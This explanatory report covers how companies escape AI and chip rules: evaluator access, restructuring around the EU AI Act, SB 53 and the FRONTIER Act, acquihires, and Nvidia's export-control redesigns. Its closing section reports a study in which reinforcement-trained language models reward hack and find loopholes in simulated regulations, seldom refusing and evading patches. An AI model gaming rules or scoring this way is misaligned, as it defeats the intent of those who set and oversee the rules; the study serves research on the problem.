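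The evaluator therefore needs to choose the tasks, keep them secret, set the number of attempts and confirm that the model under test is the one the developer uses or sells. It also needs to fine-tune the model, because further training can often bring out a hidden ability, and a rule about systems that "can easily be modified" cannot be checked without trying to modify them. A developer can prevent most of this by giving the evaluator only a chat window.

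The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, a US bill from 2025, would create a government testing programme. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would include classified evaluations, blind tests, third-party assessments and attacks at least as strong as those that models face in the real world. A developer that deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million per day of violation. The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki also directs the programme to propose measures, potentially including nationalisation, to prevent superintelligence if it seems likely to arise.

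Independent testing would make a ban on deploying dangerous models workable, but a ban on developing them also requires tests before training ends. Evaluators could test partly trained versions at fixed amounts of training compute and order the developer to stop when scores approach the limit. Abilities sometimes appear abruptly, so tests would have to be frequent and the limit set well below the level that legislators consider dangerous.

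## How can developers restructure their companies or products around AI law?

Independent testing constrains a developer only if the law applies to that developer. A developer can try to avoid the law without changing a dangerous model, by changing which company owns it, how salespeople describe it, or where customers may use it. There is little evidence so far that developers have done this to escape AI law. The best-documented case comes from merger control, where large technology companies have hired start-ups' staff and licensed their technology instead of buying the start-ups. If a developer simply splits itself into several companies, legislators can respond by treating affiliated companies as one, but independent companies can achieve much the same result by contract.

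### Three ways out of the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort possible responses to the EU AI Act by how much of the law a company would escape. The company could leave the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or move into a category with lighter duties.

The Act covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy, so a company might try to escape it by adding a token human decision-maker. A recruitment firm whose software rejects applicants could have an employee approve each rejection and argue that the software only gives advice. Applicants would be no safer, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. The firm's argument looks weak under the present Act, which lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system. It would work better under narrower rules like those proposed by Workday, which sells recruitment software. Those rules would cover AI only when it is a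 "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. A regulator applying them would need to know how often the employee overrules the software.

The Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", and does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could therefore run a project in its research division, knowing the results may end up in a product. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Courts can resist such claims, as they did when American defendants invoked patent law's "experimental use" exemption while pursuing revenue. But a similar exemption would badly weaken a ban on development, because nearly every new model begins as research.

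Releasing a model as open source offers less protection. The Act has exemptions for open-source AI, and Yew and colleagues warn that companies may claim them while withholding documentation or imposing restrictive licences. But the exemption for AI systems does not cover prohibited practices, and the exemption for general-purpose models does not cover models with systemic risk.

A company can also market a product so that it falls into a less strictly regulated category. The Act treats some educational uses of AI as high-risk and regulates them more strictly than even the most powerful general-purpose models. The maker of an exam-marking system could sell it as a general-purpose model that happens to mark exams. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a general system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A school that used the model for marking could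 therefore take on these duties, even though it would know far less about the model than its maker. Officials could guard against this by checking who buys the product and what the company's sales staff promise them.

Yew and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that such conduct had been little documented under the Act, so they drew many of their examples from other fields. They added that courts had yet to interpret the Act and might rule out some of the strategies. Since then, no court or regulator is publicly known to have found that a developer disguised a product to escape the Act. This is weak evidence of how companies will behave, because the 2026 amending law postponed most duties for high-risk systems and so removed much of the reason to disguise one.

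### Leaving the European market

The EU AI Act can still apply to a company that moves its headquarters or servers out of the EU. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when people use the output in the EU. The reason, according to Recital 22, is "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation".

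Suppose a Polish bank sends loan applications to a contractor in Serbia, whose AI scores them. The Act applies to the contractor, although nobody sold the AI in the EU. Yew and colleagues suggest that the contractor could have an employee in Serbia read each score and send the bank a personal recommendation. The contractor would then argue that the bank uses a human's work, not an AI's output. A court would have good grounds to reject this, since legislators stated the rule's purpose in a recital of the Act. But the recital refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, so a contractor might also claim that it never expected its work to reach the EU.

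Some developers openly exclude Europe in their licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denies people and companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. European customers may still use products that other companies build with these models. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea entirely. These exclusions may not be a response to the AI Act. When Meta first withheld multimodal models in 2024, its main dispute with European regulators was over using personal data for training.

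The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models partly deal with licences that exclude the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on a business that may know little about how the developer trained the model.

Withdrawing from a market counts as compliance if it removes the danger to the people the law protects. A company that stops selling a social-scoring system in Europe has done what the EU's ban requires. Withdrawal achieves less when the harm can cross borders. If a company blocks European users from a nudification app, users elsewhere can still make images of Europeans, and a model that helps people build weapons endangers Europe wherever the users are. Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips create a similar problem for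 export controls.

### Splitting the developer

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer could try to avoid them by putting its laboratory in one company and its sales in another. The Act therefore adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone controlling, controlled by or under common control with the developer, "directly or indirectly". If the laboratory earns $100 million and a sales company under the same owners earns $900 million, the laboratory's revenue counts as $1 billion.

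The rule does not cover a genuine separation. The owners could sell the sales company to outside investors and license the model to it for $400 million a year. The laboratory would fall below the revenue test, and the sales company would not be a frontier developer because it had trained no models. Customers would get the same product. SB 53 does not define control, so a court might find control if the licence let the laboratory run the sales company, much as Canadian judges looked past the investor's share of the votes in *Deans Knight*. A court would find it much harder to treat an ordinary licence at a market price as control.

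The laboratory would still have some duties. Giving a third party a model to use counts as deployment under SB 53, so the laboratory would have to publish a transparency report. But SB 53 makes an exception when the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model, and a laboratory might describe the sales company as its development partner. The EU's definition of a provider is harder to avoid this way, because it includes a company that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name.

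SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computation. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and its sister company trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The model has passed the Act's threshold of 10^26. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and each company has used only 6 × 10^25, so neither may qualify. A court could treat the two stages as one project, but an express rule adding affiliates' computation would settle the question.

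SB 53 also leaves a timing gap because its heaviest duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would avoid those duties until 2028.

### The federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, also counts affiliates' revenue, but it defines affiliates as companies that control, or are controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this omits the simplest corporate group, in which a parent directly owns its subsidiary. Judges might treat the omission as a drafting error, but legislators could remove the doubt by using California's phrase "directly or indirectly".

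The same wording appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that grew out of the draft. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees. The bill measures AI spending as well as revenue over the previous 36 months and repeats the calculation every month, so a developer would gain little by delaying a payment until January. Accounting choices could not reduce the total either, because the bill counts spending however a company records it.

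| Company test | Money counted | Companies counted together | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Those under direct or indirect common control | Affiliates' computation |
| June 2026 draft | Revenue above $50 million, or $500 million for the heaviest duties, in the previous calendar year | Those linked by control "through an intermediary" | Directly owned subsidiaries, on a literal reading |
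| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Same as the June draft | Heavy spenders with little revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Same as the June draft | Same as for large developers |

The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it meets thresholds for both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would not qualify. It would not need to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit or register, though it would still have to report serious incidents. Officials could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them.

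A developer that avoids the federal test could also avoid state duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets.

The bill would make some restructuring easier to see. A privately held large developer would have to file a statement naming everyone who owns at least 5% of it, along with former owners from the past five years, and update the statement when it transferred a frontier model to a new owner. But a developer that had already split itself into companies below the threshold for large developers would not have to file one.

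### Keeping a model in-house

A developer can also avoid rules on release by using a model only inside the company, for example to trade on financial markets or to design its next model. People outside the company could still suffer if the model escaped or somebody stole it.

Under SB 53, using a model internally does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report. Large developers must instead send California's emergency office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to approve any other schedule. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside body to assess the risks of their internal models and report at least every six months.

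The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. This power would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. It is more like an emergency brake than a red line, because a developer could build and run the model until officials found the danger imminent.

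The EU's bans already apply to much internal use because they cover "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. An employer therefore cannot avoid the ban on inferring workers' emotions from their faces by building the software itself. Training the system remains lawful, whereas the American superintelligence bill would also ban development and possession.

### Buying a start-up without buying it

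American merger law requires companies to notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. In March 2024 Microsoft got most of what it wanted from Inflection AI, a start-up valued at $4 billion, without acquiring it. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff and, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors and remained a separate company.

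Other companies soon made similar deals. Amazon hired the founders of Adept and about two-thirds of its employees in June 2024. A year later Meta hired the head of Scale AI and paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its chief executive. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, quotes a description of that deal as "a merger without the paperwork".

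European authorities examined the substance of the Inflection deal. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring the team and licensing its technology was a merger it could review, then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection was too small to meet the EU's turnover thresholds. Seven countries had asked the Commission to intervene, but they withdrew their requests after a court ruling limited its powers. Germany's competition authority reached a similar view in November, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for German merger rules to apply.

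American authorities have moved more slowly. In January 2026, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said the commission was beginning to examine these deals to ensure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, LexisNexis reports. The following month, senators urged the agencies to stop companies from avoiding ordinary reviews, according to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). In September, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a report that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its $17 billion deal to avoid scrutiny. Nvidia said the deal was good for innovation and consumers. By then, no American authority had publicly found that any of these deals broke the notification law.

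The deals show that AI companies can take on a start-up's people and technology without buying the start-up itself, but they do not prove why the companies chose this structure. A licence and job offers are quicker than a purchase and leave the start-up's debts and lawsuits with its old owners. Part of that speed comes from skipping the review, however, so it is hard to separate the commercial motive from a wish to avoid the review.

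The same structure could weaken a rule based on who trained a model. A buyer could hire a start-up's staff and license its finished model, while the training record stayed with the nearly empty start-up, which would not be the buyer's affiliate. The British decision suggests that officials could address this by asking where the team and the technology went. But that decision came six months after the deal, when Microsoft already had both. For a dangerous model, officials would need notice before the transfer.

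### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many of these problems arise because the law has to identify a particular model and the company responsible for it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large developer as a whole. Its sample rule covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on broad AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper offers this figure only as an illustration and does not specify what covered developers would have to do.

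Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly would not have met the threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. A rule based on the company would cover such a model without a new definition. It would also cover risks that arise only when models are used together, as when a developer has a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Regulators also would not need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company would report important changes whatever it called them.

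Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company already covered by the law because of its spending cannot escape by testing its models less, though it might if the law applied only to models with known dangerous abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a developer might divide its spending among several companies. Courts can already respond to this, for example by holding owners responsible for a sham company or treating linked employers as one. Only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so they expect bad-faith splits to be obvious. This is a good answer to a developer that creates ten subsidiaries, but it is less convincing for independent companies because these legal doctrines mostly depend on common ownership or control.

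A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. If better algorithms keep doubling the effect of compute every nine months, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $63 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models might become necessary, but they worry about the harm to personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation.

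The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the Carnegie proposal by counting AI spending, but it applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models and ran them together would escape the Act but not the Carnegie proposal. A spending test is a poor boundary for a ban because it would let a smaller company build the forbidden system. Legislators could apply the ban to everyone and use spending to decide which companies officials inspect routinely.

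## What have export controls on AI chips shown?

Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, twice designed products just below the limits, and officials took a year or more to respond each time. Chinese developers also rented chips in other countries and bought smuggled ones. The controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive for them, but did not stop them from training strong models.

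### The 2022 limits and the A800

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the first numeric limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporting a chip required a licence only if the chip both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The second condition, known as interconnect bandwidth, matters because a large training run spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly swap results. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that officials would presume to refuse most applications, so the licence requirement worked much like a ban.

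Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s. A month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed but an interconnect of 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it did the same with its newer H100. The Chinese version, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was lawful because its interconnect was too slow to meet the rule's other condition.

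The rule's wording did stop Nvidia from selling a full-speed chip with a software lock that customers could remove, because it covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden bandwidth. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

The bureau later concluded that chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed how much a skilled team could do with them. According to its technical report of December 2024, it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. To compensate for the slower interconnect, DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software for moving data and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to run it.

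Some companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that their compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary. The bureau replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written". It issued the new rule in October 2023, 12 months after the old one.

### Performance and density

The 2023 rule dropped interconnect bandwidth and used two other measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The 2022 measure had resembled TPP but left "operations" undefined, and exporters complained that they could calculate it in several ways.

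Take the H20, the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule:

1. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.
2. It performs 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and 296 × 8 also gives 2,368. Where the results differ, the highest counts, so a maker cannot choose a flattering format.
3. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

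The table shows how the 2023 rule treated chips for data centres.

| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Exporter must notify officials, who have 25 days to object | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Exporter must notify officials, who have 25 days to object | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

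The H20's total processing performance was about 1% below the limit of 2,400, and its performance density was about 9% below the limit of 3.2, so Nvidia avoided both the duty to notify and the need for a licence.

Removing the interconnect condition was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both chips already scored above 4,800. Export Compliance Daily, however, reported that officials said the density threshold would capture them.

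The density limit covered a different manoeuvre, which the bureau described as buying "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together match a restricted one. If a manufacturer cut the H100's design into four, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many. But each piece would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would stay at 19.4, far above the limit of 5.92, and it would still need a licence. To get below 5.92, the manufacturer would have to spread each piece over about 670 square millimetres, giving the customer a quarter of the H100's performance from a chip four-fifths its size.

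Splitting the H100 into ten chips would still avoid the controls in theory, because each chip would have a TPP of about 1,580 and the density test starts at 1,600. The customer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, making the system more expensive, more power-hungry and slower.

The bureau also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres, so that the rule would not gradually come to cover ordinary gaming hardware. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia released a version for China that scored about 4,700.

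### The H20

That month the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned manufacturers not to redesign chips to get around a limit and enable AI work in China: "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government took another 16 months to restrict the H20.

The H20 was a bigger concession than the A800. Its arithmetic speed was 15% of the H100's, so a developer needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in a training run limited by arithmetic. But it had 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and could read that memory about 20% faster. A model generating text repeatedly reads its weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed at that stage. The H20 could therefore run existing models very well.

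This became more important as developers began using more compute for inference and training models on answers those models had generated. The rule's limits were still exact, but they covered only part of what made a chip useful for AI.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia responded with the RTX Pro 6000D, which according to Reuters had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under a new limit of 1,400. Chinese demand for the chip was weak, partly because regulators in Beijing were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's scaled-down chips.

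### From refusal to case-by-case licences

The government then relaxed its own limits. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had promised to license the H20 after all. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, both qualified for this review.

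The new policy let officials approve chips with almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed, but its wording made it harder to redesign chips to fit the limit. It covered only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer could not create a special model for China. Applicants had to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. An exporter could send China at most half as many units of a product as it had shipped to American customers. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the exports also carried a 25% tariff.

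| Date | Limit | Design that met it | What the chip kept | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and interconnect of 600 GB/s, both required | A800 and H800 | The original chips' arithmetic speed for AI work | 12 months |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | H20 | 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, with faster memory | 18 months |
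| April 2025 | The H20 and chips with similar bandwidth | RTX Pro 6000D | Moderate arithmetic speed, with much slower memory | 3 months, when officials agreed to license the H20 |
| January 2026 | Licences possible below a TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | H200 and MI325X, both already on sale | Everything | 10 months, when officials restricted remote use |

The delays favoured buyers, who could stock up while a chip was lawful. When exporters asked for more notice of new rules, the bureau answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts.

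### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

A Chinese company can also try to obtain a restricted chip through a subsidiary. The 2023 rule addressed this for advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), exporters need a licence to sell these chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore subject to the same licence requirement as its parent.

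A change of administration put the headquarters test in doubt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether earlier provisions absorbed into the rule still applied. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), officials confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the headquarters test did.

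The Entity List, which restricts access to a broad range of American goods for companies the government considers a security risk, had a wider gap. For years it did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries unless officials named them too. A listed company could set up a new company abroad and buy through it. When officials added the new company to the list, the owner could create another.

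In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The rule added their shares together, so it covered a distributor owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. The bureau chose 50% because exporters already applied the same test under Treasury sanctions.

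A listed company could escape the automatic rule by reducing its stake in another company to 49%. The bureau anticipated this and told exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that called for further checks. Officials could also still list the part-owned company by name. An exporter that could not determine who owned its customer had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping.

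The rule was in force for only about six weeks, so there is almost no evidence of how well it worked. The government suspended it for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the same day, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China extended a suspension of its own controls on 16 American entities by two months, citing trade talks between the countries. The timing suggests that the ownership rule had become a bargaining chip.

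Chip manufacturers face a related problem, because a front company can order chips for a restricted company. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip made for Sophgo was found in a processor from Huawei, which was on the Entity List. Manufacturers must now presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer lacks official approval.

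### Renting chips abroad

Until that rule, a Chinese developer could lawfully rent chips it was barred from buying. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to 2009, when the bureau advised, as it did again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. The chips stayed in a data centre in, say, Malaysia or Indonesia, and only the results went to China.

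Officials knew about the practice early on. In the 2023 rule, they cited reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres outside China, and asked cloud providers to comment on possible controls. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in an Indonesian data centre.

The bureau issued a rule in November 2026, more than three years after it described the problem. It said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies must not be able to get around the controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that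 a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country.

The rule covers several ways around that number. It adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large facility into small ones. It also applies when an operator changes customers after buying the chips, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. The bureau also restored a licence requirement for shipments to many countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

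The threshold of 12 million TPP is still high, equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, but it could have done the same 2.8 million chip-hours on 760 of them in about five months. The rule would not have applied if DeepSeek had been the only Chinese customer at the data centre. A developer could also rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators. Training one model across all of them would be slow, but the developer could use each for separate experiments or to serve customers.

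Another weakness is that the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. An operator might evade it by concealing its customers, or a Chinese developer might move its parent company to Singapore and fall outside the headquarters test. Morrison Foerster also says that some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

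Congress has tried to limit remote access by statute, which a later administration could not withdraw by itself. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. On 3 December Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

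### Smuggling and lawful sales

Nvidia's redesigned chips and the overseas rentals were lawful. Smuggling is evasion and needs a different remedy, because a better definition of a restricted chip does not stop someone from shipping one under a false label.

The scale of smuggling is very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Lawful sales are easier to estimate. In July 2024 the Financial Times cited a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20 chips that year, worth about $12 billion. Nvidia later reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the three months to April 2025.

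Lawful chips far outnumbered smuggled ones in 2024, but the smuggled chips were more powerful. A million H20s provide about 2.4 billion TPP. If all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, they provided about 2.2 billion. Compared with the H20s, smuggling added only 7% as much computing power at the low end of the estimates, but 300,000 smuggled chips would have added twice as much. It is therefore unclear whether redesign or smuggling did more to weaken the controls that year.

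Closing a lawful route may also increase smuggling. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. Many were newer and much more powerful than the H20, so some buyers would probably have wanted them even if the H20 had stayed legal.

### Did the controls fail?

Critics can point out that the first limits barely reduced what a chip could do. Nvidia's customers had a year to buy A800s and H800s, and DeepSeek used H800s to train a model that competed with leading American ones. Chinese companies could then buy the H20, a good chip for running models, and rent the best chips from foreign data centres. The controls also encouraged Chinese manufacturers to replace American suppliers. The bureau acknowledged that its restrictions might create this opportunity and promised to watch for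 it.

Defenders of the controls can reply that each of these routes cost more than buying an unrestricted chip. The 2024 forecast implies a price of about $12,000 for an H20. H100s commonly sold for $25,000 to $30,000 and did arithmetic almost seven times as fast, so Chinese buyers paid roughly three times as much for the same speed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main constraint was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

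The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This is a forecast by a company with an interest in the outcome, and the new rule still allows some rentals. But if it is roughly right, renting chips through the gap in the controls had been roughly halving the time Moonshot needed for each release.

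There is stronger evidence that the controls raised costs than that they changed what Chinese developers eventually achieved. Nobody can observe how fast those developers would have progressed without controls, and scarcity may have pushed them towards more efficient methods. The controls failed most clearly with the A800, in which Nvidia preserved nearly everything the rule was meant to withhold. The 2023 limits partly worked even though Nvidia designed the H20 to fit them, because buyers of that chip gave up most of the arithmetic speed.

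## Can AI systems find loopholes faster than lawmakers close them?

AI systems can find many loopholes in written rules, but nobody has shown whether this helps companies more than lawmakers. Lawmakers were slow even before companies had such help. Nvidia announced its first redesigned chip a month after the 2022 export rule, and officials took another 11 months to respond. If a model can cut that first month to a day, officials will have to respond faster or write rules that are harder to get around.

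### Training a model inside a set of rules

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Models trained this way sometimes "reward hack", meaning they score well without doing what their trainers wanted. Liu and colleagues suspected that models could exploit regulations in the same way, because regulations also set measurable targets and leave part of their purpose unstated.

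Researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations, such as those on drug patents and share sales by company insiders, as they stood before anyone closed certain known loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes. The last 20 keep the logic of the invented systems but move them to imaginary worlds, such as a magical academy.

The model in the main experiment was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Each round of training had five steps:

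1. Qwen read the rules, the scoring system and any patches so far, then wrote six plans for scoring as highly as possible. The instructions did not mention loopholes.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved, what would follow from them and how many points they earned. Qwen could not see the list of possible actions or their effects.
3. A plan that broke a patch earned no reward. The others earned a reward based on their rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
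4. The training software adjusted Qwen to make the better plans more likely.
5. Gemini wrote a patch for each loophole that had worked, and the patch joined the rules for the next round.

Qwen had 60 attempts at each system over ten rounds. The table compares its results with those of three methods that used the same number of attempts but left the model unchanged. Recall is the share of known loopholes that a method found, and precision is the share of its plans that matched a known loophole.

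| Method | Recall, real regulations | Precision, real regulations | Recall, invented systems | Recall, imaginary worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans written at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

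Reinforcement learning did best on real regulations. But Qwen found more than half of the known loopholes without extra training, so it already had most of the ability. Four other downloadable models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, found 46% to 52% after the same training. A company would therefore not need a frontier model to search for loopholes.

The models' own safeguards did little to stop them from finding loopholes. Qwen often refused a blunt request to hack the system, but almost never refused a request to maximise a score. When Liu and colleagues later asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by 20 delayed Qwen's first loophole but barely changed how many it found, probably because a plan that avoids the penalised outcome scores the same however large the penalty is.

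### How the patches fared

When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds for five of the real regulations, the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches, from 12 in the basketball salary rules to 65 in the airline ticket rules. Many of Gemini's patches banned whatever had visibly earned the points but left the underlying method available. In the drug patent and credit card systems, Qwen adapted its plans to the wording of the patches but kept using the same basic scheme.

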